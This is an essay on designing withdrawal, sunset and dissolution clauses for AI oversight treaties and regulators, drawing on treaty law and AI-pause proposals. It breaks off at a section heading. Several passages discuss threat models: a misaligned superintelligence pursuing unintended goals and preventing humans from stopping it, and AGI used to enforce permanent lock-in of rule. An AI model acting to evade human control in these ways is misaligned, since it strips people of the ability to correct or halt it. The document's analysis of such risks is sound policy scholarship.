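# Exit rights, sunset clauses and reversibility in the design of AI governance institutions

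## What withdrawal, expiry and dissolution clauses do

Withdrawal, expiry and dissolution clauses in a treaty or statute set out who may leave, when powers run out and how an institution closes. In AI governance they matter most for oversight bodies, which are national or international institutions with power to inspect, license, limit or halt AI development. Governments and researchers have proposed such bodies because they fear that advanced AI could do harm on a very large scale or escape human control.

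A body with the power to stop dangerous AI projects can also stop harmless ones. Its rules may rest on an estimate of the danger that was wrong from the start or became outdated as the technology changed. The body may also be captured, meaning that a state, company or faction gains control of it and uses it for its own ends. If nobody can leave or close the body, these problems remain. But if any member can leave whenever it wants, the body may no longer exist when the others most need it, since a limit on AI development protects each member only while its rivals also keep to it.

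*Flexibility in International Agreements*, by the legal scholar Laurence Helfer, describes the same dilemma for treaties in general. An exit clause insures states against a bargain that turns bad, so more of them sign and they accept deeper commitments. Once the treaty is in force, the same clause tempts them to leave whenever compliance becomes burdensome, and partners who expect this put less effort into complying. If exit is very hard, some states will refuse to sign, and others will sign and then cheat when compliance becomes more burdensome.

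*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Lennart Finke, 2026) examines a scenario in which cheating is the bigger worry. Finke assumes that no signatory could switch off another's computers, so the main penalty for a violation would be a damaged reputation. A government that had changed its mind about the risks, and had no lawful way out, would then need little incentive to break the rules. The argument depends heavily on that assumption. Some proposals would have signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and if that worked, a treaty could offer much narrower exit rights.

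### Four ways to undo a regime

Withdrawal is a member's lawful, unilateral departure from a treaty or organisation. Treaty drafters also call it "denunciation" (Helfer 2012, *Terminating Treaties*). The departing government usually announces its decision and then waits out a notice period, during which it still owes every duty. The treaty normally continues for the remaining parties, however few, unless its text sets a minimum. The 1952 Convention on the Political Rights of Women, for example, would end if its parties fell below six. A two-party treaty ends when either party withdraws, so an AI agreement between only the United States and China would end if either country left.

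A sunset clause ends a law, power or institution on a set date unless somebody renews it, so a regime can end without anyone deciding to end it. The renewal default is what happens if nobody acts by that date, and drafters can choose whether the regime ends or continues. A law or mandate lapses when it ends because renewal failed, whether or not anyone wanted it to end. For example, a parliament deadlocked over an unrelated budget could let an AI regulator lapse even though most members supported the regulator.

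The rules can also change while the institution stays. Members can amend a treaty if as many of them agree as its amendment clause requires. Rules under a statute can be changed by the legislature or an agency to which it has delegated the job. An amendment can have the same effect as repeal. Finke points out that raising a limit on AI training far enough amounts to terminating the agreement. Drafters can plan some changes in advance. A relaxation condition sets a test that must be met before limits on AI development loosen, and a snapback restores suspended restrictions unless a vote stops it.

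Finally, the members together, or the legislature that created the institution, can dissolve it. Dissolution formally closes the institution and disposes of its assets, records and duties, so it involves more than ending the underlying treaty. An AI inspectorate would leave behind staff, money and confidential reports on other people's most sensitive technology, and somebody would have to take charge of them.

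Helfer notes that unilateral mechanisms typically reduce uncertainty only for the states that use them, while collective ones reduce it for all parties. For example, a member that quits a captured AI body frees itself but leaves the rest inside. Amending or closing the body would help everyone, but both require votes that the captor may by then control.

### When a treaty has no exit clause

If a treaty omits these clauses, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (FCDO 1980) supplies default rules. The Convention was adopted in 1969 and has been in force since 1980. It had 119 parties in May 2026. The United States signed but never ratified it, though American officials have long accepted much of it as customary law, the unwritten law that binds states through their practice. Helfer considers it an open question whether the rules on exit are also customary law.

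Security treaties, the group an AI treaty would probably belong to, often lack an exit clause. Helfer reports a study by Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau of 142 randomly chosen treaties, 60 per cent of which had one. Almost all the human rights agreements had an exit clause, but fewer than half of the security agreements did.

Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, parties may leave or terminate a treaty in the way its text provides, or at any time if all of them agree. If nineteen of twenty members want to end an AI treaty that has no termination procedure, the twentieth can keep it in force by refusing consent.

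Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party usually cannot withdraw from a treaty that has no exit clause. It may do so only if the negotiators meant to allow withdrawal or if the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. A government that wanted to leave an AI treaty with no exit clause would therefore have to show that one of these exceptions applied and give at least twelve months' notice.

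That argument could go badly wrong for an AI treaty, as the drafting history shows. The International Law Commission, the UN body of lawyers that prepared the Convention, could not agree on the rule. In 1957 Gerald Fitzmaurice proposed a presumption that a treaty without an exit clause lasts indefinitely, with exceptions such as alliances and commercial treaties. Humphrey Waldock later tried to replace the presumption with two lists. States could leave commercial treaties, alliances, technical cooperation agreements and the founding treaties of international organisations, but not treaties that fixed boundaries, made peace or provided for disarmament. The commissioners split over the lists, and the final article relies instead on the treaty's "nature" and the parties' intention. Helfer records that scholars still dispute what those words cover. A treaty that capped AI development and also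 founded an agency to police the cap would fit both of Waldock's lists, so each side in a dispute over withdrawal would have a reasonable case.

North Korea provoked the best-known dispute of this kind in 1997, when it tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty with no exit clause. The UN Human Rights Committee concluded that it could not leave. Other human rights treaties of the same period had exit clauses, so the omission looked deliberate, and the Committee held that the rights belonged to the people living in the country, whatever its government did. The UN Secretary-General reached the same result under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which required the consent of every other party, and Denmark refused. North Korea sent the Committee an overdue report in 2000, which suggests that it had accepted that it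 was still bound. A political settlement can leave the legal position less clear. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, although the Charter has no exit clause either, and after it returned both sides treated its absence as a pause in participation.

Article 60 covers material breach, which means repudiating the treaty in a way the Convention does not permit, or violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. If inspectors caught one member secretly training an AI system above an agreed limit, the other members could unanimously agree to remove that member from the treaty or to end it for everyone. Without unanimity, a single member may suspend the treaty for itself if the breach "radically changes the position of every party", as a secret lead in AI might well do. A state that suspends a treaty has not left it, though, and under Article 72 it must avoid acts that would obstruct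 a return to the treaty. It is hard to see how a crash programme to build a stronger system could meet that duty.

**Article 62** covers a fundamental change of circumstances. The parties must not have foreseen the change. The old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the new ones must radically transform the duties that remain. A party cannot rely on a change caused by its own breach. Finke gives a likely AI example, in which a state outside the treaty gains a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the signatories have.

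An outside rival catching up is a weaker ground for leaving a treaty than it looks, because any competent negotiator would foresee it. The International Court of Justice has also applied a strict test. In 1997 it rejected Hungary's attempt to leave a 1977 treaty on building dams on the Danube, which rested partly on new environmental knowledge. The judges found that such developments were not completely unforeseen, and that the treaty already had articles for taking them into account. An AI treaty with a good review clause would be even harder to leave on this ground. States that want to be able to leave if an outside rival catches up should therefore write that right into the treaty.

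A state that pleads breach or changed circumstances must also notify the other parties in writing, with reasons, and give them at least three months to object, except in cases of special urgency. If a party objects, they must seek a peaceful settlement. If they haven't reached one after twelve months, any party to the dispute may start conciliation. Appointing the conciliators can take about eight months if the parties miss their deadlines and the UN Secretary-General has to make the appointments, and the conciliators' report can take another twelve. The whole process can therefore last nearly three years, and the report is not binding. The notifying state may revoke its notice at any time before it takes effect.

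Under Article 70, ending or leaving a treaty releases a state from future duties but doesn't affect the rights and obligations it already has. A member that leaves an AI agency owing two years of contributions still owes them, but its duty to admit the agency's inspectors ends on the day its withdrawal takes effect. Drafters who want that duty to last longer need a survival clause, which keeps some duties binding on a member after it has left.

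### Why a sunset clause does something different in national law

States can bind themselves to one another, but a legislature normally cannot bind its successors. A later parliament can repeal a law by the ordinary procedure, even if the parliament that passed it declared it permanent. Constitutional provisions are the main exception. Because legislators can already repeal an ordinary statute, a sunset clause gives them no new power to end it, but makes it expire if they do nothing.

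That can matter a great deal when passing a law is difficult. Suppose the US Congress creates an AI regulator with no expiry date. A president who likes the regulator can veto a repeal, and because Congress needs two thirds of both chambers to override a veto, 34 of the 100 senators are enough to save it. If the law instead has a five-year sunset, a president who dislikes the regulator can veto its renewal, and 34 senators are enough to block an override and let the regulator expire. The sunset therefore shifts the advantage to the regulator's opponents, even though the voting rules are the same.

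If a legislature repeals the statute that implements a treaty, the state is still bound by the treaty's obligations to the other parties until it lawfully withdraws.

### What there is to design

Much of the law on advanced AI depends on a compute threshold, the number of arithmetic operations used in training above which an AI system falls under a rule. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. California's frontier-AI law, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Such thresholds are convenient for regulators because a developer can estimate the number of operations before training begins.

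A computation threshold in a treaty that nobody can amend would also gradually become outdated. Finke observes that AI would keep improving under a fixed cap, because better data and algorithms get more out of the same computation. If such advances halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, then after about three years and four months a model trained with 10²⁵ operations would match one that takes 10²⁶ today.

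The laws now in force mostly require disclosure. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus on making developers of the most capable models adopt and publish safety frameworks, which describe how they will test for and manage severe risks. A state legislature can repeal its own law of this kind, but Congress can also override it. The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill of June 2026, would for three years override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

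*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts, each of which would create a regulator in the US Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None was law in early December 2026. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which Hashim and colleagues describe as in effect putting the Trump administration's current approach into statute. That would make the approach harder to reverse, since a president can usually drop an executive policy without asking Congress.

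The EU AI Act already gives the European Commission power to order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. No national parliament can repeal the Act. Changing it requires a Commission proposal and the agreement of the European Parliament and the member governments, and a country can escape it entirely only by leaving the Union.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the closest any treaty comes to a working example. It sets standards on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and creates a conference of its parties that has no power to license or halt anything. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories in mid-June 2026. The treaty enters into force only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states (Wahl, *Anniversary of CoE's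 AI Convention*). The European Union ratified it in May 2026, but the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* gives no date on which the treaty took effect for the EU.

The international bodies that would need the most careful exit clauses have been proposed but not created. Some proposals would limit AI development, such as the 2025 proposal by Aaron Scher and colleagues to cap training computation, which Finke takes as a model. Others would pool development in a joint international research organisation. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, collected forty-nine proposals for new AI institutions of all kinds but left open what rules should govern changes to an institution's mandate. In 2026, Finke found that ways to weaken or end a limit on AI had still received little attention, because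 most authors had started with the restrictions themselves.

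## Deciding what must stay correctable and what must hold

Before drafting any clause, the founders of an AI oversight body must decide which mistakes they want to be able to undo. No single clause corrects all of them, and a clause that corrects one can make another more likely. A right to withdraw, for example, lets a member escape rules that are too strict but does nothing about rules that are too lax.

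### Mistakes in the regime itself

The simplest mistake is a wrong technical rule. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. They suggest low limits because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous system, and they think a limit set too high could do enormous harm. But a limit set too low would ban harmless training. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models already public in 2025, took roughly four and five times as much computation as the treaty would allow. If danger began only at 10²⁷ operations, the treaty would ban harmless training runs across a thousandfold range of computation. The proposal therefore lets the parties change the thresholds after the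 treaty takes effect.

Even a well-chosen limit becomes obsolete as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. They also cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer architecture behind today's language models, saved as much computation as about two years of ordinary progress. After a jump like that, members would need to tighten the limit quickly, and a right to leave would not help them do it.

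A body overreaches when it extends its powers beyond the danger that justified them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the AI developer Anthropic wants governments to be able to block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm, but warns against "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power". Anthropic has an interest in narrow powers because such a regulator would police it, but the concern is reasonable. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would restrict research that advances AI towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. An inspector who applied that restriction to medical imaging software would be overreaching, even if they acted in good faith.

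A company might capture the body. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. A slowdown that preserved the current ranking would benefit whichever company was ahead, however sincere its reasons. States can capture a body too. Scher and colleagues would start with only the United States and China on the treaty's Executive Council, partly because a small group can change the rules quickly. This would also make it easier for them to change the rules in their own favour.

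A mandate can also outlive its purpose, even if its limits still work as intended. Finke warns that an agreement with no test for relaxing it could continue after its members had dealt with the risks, and that some actors might spend money to keep it in place. Legislators will struggle to notice that a law is no longer needed if nobody measures its effects. An analysis in Lawfare finds that many US state AI laws provide too little support for gathering such evidence and lack sunset clauses that would prompt a review.

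### Mistakes that an easy way out invites

The most obvious danger of an easy exit is defection, where a member leaves or cheats to get ahead of the others. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Will MacAskill, describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma. The United States and China might both prefer that everyone develop AI slowly, but if one does, the other can gain by racing. When AI is improving very fast, a government might hope to overtake its rival before the rival finds out. A lawful right to withdraw could make defection easier, because a government could leave without breaking the treaty.

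An accidental lapse can do damage that a later renewal doesn't repair. Suppose an agreement expires during a deadlock and the members restore it two months later. A company may have trained a dangerous model in the meantime, and that model will still exist after the renewal. Scher and colleagues point out that once such a system exists, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new ones, which requires more invasive inspection. Finke notes that developers who expect no renewal can also use the time before expiry to prepare for a larger effort.

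An exit right may also give a member leverage even if it never leaves. A treaty to halt advanced AI would achieve little without the United States or China, so either could demand weaker inspections as a condition of staying. Making the end of the limits depend on one state creates similar leverage. Finke considers a rule under which the limits would end only after a global AI project had formed with a particular state as a member. That state could prolong the limits by declining to join.

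### The case for binding commitment

The argument for making a treaty hard to leave starts with how little a partial halt achieves. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years before the next developer reached the same point. If a leading member left and resumed training, the others would have to choose between falling behind and resuming too. Amodei describes much the same dilemma for a company, where not building AI may leave it to authoritarian powers but building it too fast is reckless.

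Such a race might end in permanent harm that no review conference could correct. Scher and colleagues fear a misaligned superintelligence, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend and can prevent humans from stopping it. They think it would plausibly cause human extinction, and report that many experts put the chance of extinction from future AI at around 10 per cent.

Members might also have little time to respond when a state leaves. The proposed treaty would keep existing AI chips in use under inspection, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a state that decided to flout it might move quickly. If members instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose the milder option to preserve the benefits of current AI, and they rely on inspections and a willingness to enforce the rules.

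MacAskill's essay also gives a reason to doubt that one state's departure must lead the others to leave. He expects most leaders to dislike an economy that doubled every six months, since they might lose power. Governments would also probably detect a rival's acceleration through spying. They would then be playing a repeated game, in which a state that sped up could expect the others to respond, so cooperation would be easier to sustain. The argument depends on the others having time to respond, which they might not have if a few months' lead were enough to dominate them.

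### The case for keeping a way out

The opposing argument also concerns permanent harm, but from human rule. Past regimes eventually changed because rulers died, their successors disagreed with them or outsiders defeated them. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do essentially all economically useful human work, could remove those checks.

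He describes how a dominant power might make a constitution permanent. It would train an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it, then give that AGI authority over the police and armed forces. It would store copies of the AGI in several places so that nobody could destroy them all, and periodically reload the original to check that later versions had kept the same goals. Two countries could enforce a treaty the same way if each could verify that the other's military and police AIs would obey it. A withdrawal clause in such a treaty would be useless unless the AIs also had instructions to honour it.

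Rulers could turn temporary control into permanent control. MacAskill imagines a world government that can secure its position for ten years, uses those years to secure the next twenty, and uses those to secure forty more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". This possibility is a reason to distrust emergency powers that come with only a promise of later review, because the people who hold them may be able to prevent the review.

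An international body that built AI itself would be especially dangerous to make permanent. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, explains how the first successful AGI project might become a world government without anyone planning it. The project must decide whom its AGI obeys, and the obvious choice is its own governing board. If the AGI quickly improved itself into a superintelligence, the board could automate almost the whole economy, disarm other countries and stop them from building rivals. MacAskill and Hadshar stress that nobody knows how fast or concentrated such an advance would be. They favour an interim arrangement in which several democratic governments share control, so that if one became authoritarian the others could oppose it.

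Shared control can still leave one country very hard to overrule. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill proposes a project with a monopoly on training the most advanced models, in which the United States would have 52 per cent of the votes. It could pass ordinary decisions alone and block major ones, including treaty amendments, which would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. MacAskill relies partly on physical checks, which would give leaders of all the founding countries access to kill switches for the data centres and each country part of the encrypted models. Those measures might work against a government that had stopped respecting votes.

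### Which harm is harder to undo?

Extinction is irreversible, but a withdrawal is several steps away from it. The departing state has to resume training, somebody has to build a superintelligence, and that system has to escape human control. Until a system exists that nobody can stop, governments can still negotiate or impose sanctions. They lose time in the meanwhile, though, and they have less to spare if the treaty was signed late. If members already hold models that can automate most AI research, a departure leaves far fewer chances to recover than it would have some years earlier. The argument for tight exit rules therefore becomes stronger as AI advances.

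The claim that rule by AGI would be permanent is also open to doubt. The economist Robin Hanson disputed it on the blog Overcoming Bias in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. He observes that firms, cities and nations can outlive their founders, but their values still change greatly. Software doesn't age as people do, but it also changes and decays. Hanson thinks permanent control would require a single AI to surge far ahead of everyone else, which he considers unlikely. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing very fast since about that summer. This makes a surge harder to dismiss than it was in 2022, but it doesn't show that one project would leave all the others behind.

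Hanson nonetheless thinks central power is dangerous, and he applies that concern to MacAskill's remedies. The book acknowledges a "lock-in paradox", in which society may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to limit competition between countries could itself cause the lock-in MacAskill fears.

That objection is weaker against an inspectorate than against a joint AI project. An inspectorate that only halts training has no superintelligence to enforce its rule. It would still track chips and monitor researchers, and Scher and colleagues concede that an authoritarian government could misuse those powers. They answer that the current path is much riskier, because perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) also explores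 an unlikely but severe outcome in which AGI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. Refusing to create an oversight body would not remove the danger of concentrated power.

Defection could therefore produce the entrenched rule that advocates of reversibility fear. A country that left a treaty, won the race to superintelligence and kept control of it might dominate other countries indefinitely. So the case for making exit hard is strongest for the ban on training dangerous systems. The governing body's own command over AI or armed force most needs to remain correctable.

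A body may also move from one role to the other. Scher and colleagues suggest that creating a globally monitored AI project could be one condition for lifting the restrictions they propose. If the inspectorate took on that project, exit terms written for inspectors would no longer be adequate, so the founders should require members to agree on new ones before the project begins.

### What the ability to change course is worth

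Option value is the value of being able to change course after learning more, which differs from the value of waiting. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that many safety advocates, including Anthropic, had focused on policies that "preserve optionality", such as transparency laws and chip export controls, and that these were not enough. An option to act later is worth little if the danger arrives before anyone can use it.

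An invented example shows how option value works for an oversight regime. Suppose a proposed regime has a 70 per cent chance of being good, which is worth +10, and a 30 per cent chance of being bad, which is worth −10. If the founders make it permanent, its expected value is:

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4

Now suppose members can end a bad regime without loss as soon as they recognise it. The bad outcome is then worth 0 and the expected value rises from 4 to 7, so the option to end the regime is worth 3.

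Reversibility may also endanger a good regime. Let r be the chance that a good regime collapses because members can leave it or let it lapse, and let a collapse be worth −20. The expected value becomes:

0.7 × [(1 − r) × 10 + r × (−20)] = 7 − 21r

This equals 4 when r is one seventh, so reversibility is better if the chance of collapse is below about 14 per cent, and permanence is better above that.

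The break-even point depends heavily on the invented numbers. If a collapse is worth −200, reversibility is the worse choice once r exceeds about 2 per cent. If instead a bad permanent regime is worth −100, permanence has an expected value of −23, and reversibility is better even if collapse is certain. A person who fears extinction and a person who fears permanent tyranny can therefore agree on the method and reach opposite answers. When the possible losses are that large, small changes in a guessed probability can change which option is better.

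The assumption that members can always end a bad regime is also optimistic. If a captor can block half of their attempts to end it, the break-even chance of collapse falls to about 7 per cent. A bad regime may do lasting damage before anyone ends it. Members will often disagree about whether a regime is bad, and a government that wants to race has a strong incentive to say that it is.

The example also understates the case for reversibility by assuming that the regime will exist whether or not states can leave it. As Helfer argues about treaties in general, some states will refuse to sign if they can't leave. A permanent treaty that a major AI power never joins might be worth much less than 4.

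### Matching clauses to mistakes

The founders can make different choices for different parts of the regime. For example, they can make a training limit easy to adjust but hard to leave, and give the body's emergency powers a short term.

| Mistake | Example | Clause that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong technical rule | A compute threshold bans harmless training | Quick amendment of technical limits, with a snapback if a looser limit proves dangerous |
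| Obsolescence | A better algorithm makes a limit too lax | Regular reviews, with power to tighten limits between them |
| Overreach | Inspectors apply a research ban to medical imaging | Narrow definition of powers and a right of appeal |
| Capture | One state exempts its own AI project | Fixed terms that the captor cannot renew alone, with withdrawal as a last resort |
| Mandate that outlives its purpose | Limits remain after the danger has passed | Relaxation condition or sunset clause |
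| Defection | A member leaves in order to race | Notice period and a survival clause covering inspections |
| Accidental lapse | A deadlocked vote ends the regime | Renewal default under which the regime continues for a limited time |
| Threat to leave | A major power demands weaker inspections | Withdrawal only for stated reasons, with duties that survive departure |

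## Drafting the right to withdraw

Most treaties allow their members to leave. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016) found withdrawal provisions in 70 per cent of a sample of more than 200 international agreements. Only 13 of the agreements had no withdrawal provision, no end date and no escape clause (a clause that temporarily excuses a member from some duties). An AI treaty that bound its members forever would be very unusual.

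### Whether to let members leave

An exit clause makes states more willing to join a treaty and to promise more at first, but later makes them less willing to rely on one another. Under an AI treaty, relying on the others might mean cancelling a power station planned for data centres or letting the staff of a national AI laboratory disperse. If exit is easy, members might obey the limits but keep everything ready for a restart, and each would then see the others' preparations as a reason to continue its own.

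A strict withdrawal clause can also deter states from joining if they are less serious about complying, as Helfer (2005) notes in *Exiting Treaties*. That may help a treaty that can work without those states, but a limit on AI development needs both the United States and China, however doubtful they are.

Another reason to allow withdrawal is that a government that withdraws has to announce its plans publicly and wait, whereas one that cheats tries to hide its training runs. The other members can use the notice period to negotiate or prepare. However, a state that leaves by the proper procedure has broken no rule, so the other members can no longer use the treaty's own penalties against it.

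Helfer compared handbooks of standard treaty clauses and sorted the ways of handling withdrawal into six types:

- Members may leave at any time.
- Members may not leave for a fixed number of years.
- Members may leave only at set intervals.
- Members may leave on a single occasion, which the treaty identifies by a date or an event.
- A member leaves automatically when it ratifies a later agreement.
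- The treaty has no exit clause.

Allowing withdrawal only at set intervals makes departures predictable. Conventions of the International Labour Organization (ILO) typically allow members to withdraw during a one-year window every ten years. Ten years is far too long for AI, but even a yearly window could cause trouble, because a member that suspected others of planning to leave would have to decide whether to leave too before the window closed. A clause that automatically withdraws members when they join a later agreement looks more useful. If a new technique made an AI treaty obsolete, its members could move to a replacement one by one, with no gap between leaving the old treaty and joining the new one.

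Drafters can also choose how much of the treaty a member may leave. Unless the text provides otherwise, a state that withdraws must leave the whole treaty. An AI treaty could, for example, let a member quit a programme of shared safety research but remain bound by the limit on training.

A treaty can also forbid withdrawal, though few do. Helfer's example is the 1934 treaty between the United States and Cuba, under which the American lease of Guantánamo Bay continues until both countries agree to end it or the United States abandons the base. Finke recommends a withdrawal clause for an AI agreement mainly because a state outside it might be able to build the most advanced AI systems. If no such state existed, he would leave the clause out. He cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, a 1922 agreement that limited the warships of the main naval powers, and the disputes over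 withdrawals from later arms treaties.

The naval treaty is weak evidence for having no exit and better evidence for a long minimum term, because after about 14 years any party could give two years' notice, without a reason, and the treaty would then end for everyone. Drafters who want no withdrawal should write that into the text, because leaving out a withdrawal clause would invite the argument described earlier about whether the treaty's "nature" implies a right to leave.

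### Exit as protection against a majority

Some members will want a way out because the others can outvote them. In *Insuring the weak*, Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans model this as a game between two blocs in an international organisation: a core with enough votes to change policy and a weak bloc without enough. "Weak" refers to votes, not armies or money, so the United States could be weak in a body that gave every country one vote.

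Let θ be the weak bloc's benefit from the organisation's original policies, compared with having no organisation. The core then proposes a new policy that gains it x and costs the weak bloc x, which leaves the weak bloc with θ − x. In an AI inspectorate, the policy might exempt the leading countries' own projects from inspection. Suppose θ is 3 and the core proposes an x of 5. The weak bloc would end up with:

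3 − 5 = −2

Whether the weak bloc stays depends on how much it would lose by leaving. Without an exit right, a bloc that leaves anyway loses w through legal trouble, disruption and damage to its reputation. If w is 4, leaving is worth −4 and staying −2, so the weak bloc stays. The core could even raise x to 7 (θ + w) before the weak bloc would leave.

With a free exit right, the weak bloc would leave, because leaving is worth 0 and staying is worth −2. The core would then lose its own benefits from the organisation. It can foresee this, so it proposes an x of 3, the most that the weak bloc will accept. A free exit right therefore caps x at θ even if nobody leaves.

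A right to exit protects the weak bloc less than a veto would. At an x of 3, the bloc has lost its whole benefit from membership and is no better off than if it had never joined, whereas a veto would have let it keep all 3. The core prefers to offer exit for this reason, so Daßler and colleagues predict that exit clauses will be more common where members can be outvoted than where every decision needs unanimity.

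Daßler and colleagues tested the prediction on international organisations founded between 1945 and 2014. In their basic sample of 264, withdrawal clauses appeared in 41 per cent of the organisations that decided by unanimity, 57 per cent of those with one vote per member, and 77 per cent of those with weighted votes. They also ran a regression on the 171 organisations with complete data, controlling for subject area, differences in members' power and other factors. The estimated probability of a clause was almost 70 per cent without unanimity and about 40 per cent with it. They don't claim that voting rules cause exit clauses, since founders choose both at the same time.

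The pattern suggests that smaller countries would ask for an exit right before joining an AI body controlled by a few powers, such as MacAskill's proposed AGI project, which would give the United States 52 per cent of the votes. But the simple model assumes that a departure does no harm beyond ending the benefits of cooperation, whereas in AI one member's exit can endanger all the others.

Daßler and colleagues partly allow for this with what they call a commitment problem, in which a bloc that leaves gains an extra amount γ and those who remain bound lose the same amount. The weak bloc then stays only if θ − x is at least γ. If θ is still 3 and γ is 1, the core can take at most 2. If γ is 4, the weak bloc leaves even if the core takes nothing. In an AI race γ could easily be that large, because a member that resumed training while its rivals remained paused might gain a decisive lead. A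 free exit right would then do little to restrain the majority and would make the treaty much more likely to break up.

When the commitment problem is severe, with γ at least as large as w, the model predicts that the core will offer neither a veto nor an exit right. The weak bloc will still join, because its temptation to leave unlawfully already forces the core to treat it well. With both γ and w at 4, the core can again take no more than 3. This result depends on everyone knowing these amounts and on the weak bloc being able to profit from leaving, whereas a country with no AI industry can't threaten to win a race.

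The model also makes the leaver's gain equal to the others' loss. If the core could leave as well, both blocs would return to where they stood before the organisation existed. Neither could return to that position if a departing state built a system that nobody could control, and that state would suffer with everyone else. Daßler and colleagues used an organisation's enforcement powers as a stand-in for severe commitment problems and found no clear link with exit clauses, so the regression doesn't settle how founders handle such problems.

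A narrower exit right might protect outvoted members at less risk. The International Criminal Court normally requires a year's notice to withdraw, but a state that has been outvoted on certain amendments to the court's founding treaty may leave immediately. An AI treaty could offer fast exit when a majority expands the body's powers or changes its voting rules. This right should not apply to votes to tighten a compute threshold. Otherwise, a sudden advance in algorithms would force members to tighten the threshold, and that vote would let the state most eager to exploit the advance leave immediately.

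### How long members must stay first

A minimum period of membership gives a new regime time to start working before any member can leave. Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, a party can give notice only once the treaty has been in force for it for three years, and withdrawal takes effect a year after that at the earliest, so no party can leave in its first four years.

Helfer notes that treaties count the initial period during which members cannot withdraw from different dates. If an AI treaty counted from its own entry into force, a state that joined near the end of that period could leave almost at once. It might join to get the access to AI infrastructure that Scher and colleagues suggest as an incentive, learn how the inspections worked, and then leave. Counting from the date each state ratifies would prevent this.

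A long minimum membership term is easiest to defend when joining requires a sacrifice that other members must match. Suppose two countries agree to dismantle their largest AI data centres over two years. If either could leave after the first year, the one that had dismantled faster would be at a disadvantage, so both would have a reason to go slowly. A three-year minimum would cover the whole dismantling period. But it would also keep a member in the body for three years even if the body turned out to be captured, so the fast exit for outvoted members should apply from the first day.

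### Grounds and explanations

Most withdrawal clauses let a state leave for any reason or none. Helfer reports that a typical notice is a formal letter of two or three paragraphs. Arms-control treaties are usually stricter. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles, let a party leave if it decided that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject had jeopardised its "supreme interests". The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention contain close variants, and Finke recommends that AI agreements also allow withdrawal on the basis of extraordinary events.

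The leaving state alone judges whether events are extraordinary, whether they relate to the treaty and whether its supreme interests are at stake, so the formula restricts withdrawal less than its wording suggests. A government that had merely fallen behind in AI could claim all three. The other members might call the claim absurd, but under the standard wording they couldn't stop the withdrawal on that ground. Finke rates the formula low on accuracy, meaning that its use would be weak evidence of whether the danger from AI had passed.

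Drafters could give the judgement to an outside body, such as a court or a panel of technical experts, but a great power would be unlikely to accept a foreign panel's view of its supreme interests and might refuse to sign. A less ambitious option is to list events that would justify a faster exit, such as an inspectorate's finding that a state outside the treaty had trained a system above the limit. A member could still leave for other reasons but would have to wait longer. The list would need some protection against abuse, since a member could secretly help an outsider cross the limit to create an excuse for leaving quickly.

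A treaty can require members to explain why they are leaving without limiting their grounds for doing so. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines does this, and the explanation must be full. The ILO's conventions don't require reasons, but the organisation often asks for them, and governments often give them after consulting employers and workers. Members withdrawing from the Biological Weapons Convention send their statement of reasons to the UN Security Council.

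In an AI treaty, a government's explanation for leaving would matter most when the remaining members could fix the problem. If it gave notice because inspectors had leaked its companies' secrets, the others could offer better safeguards before the notice period ended. If it gave notice because of an outsider's secret project, they could put pressure on the outsider together. The evidence for such a project would probably come from spying, and a government won't publish its sources. The treaty could therefore let it show the evidence in confidence to a few members and publish only a summary.

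### How much notice

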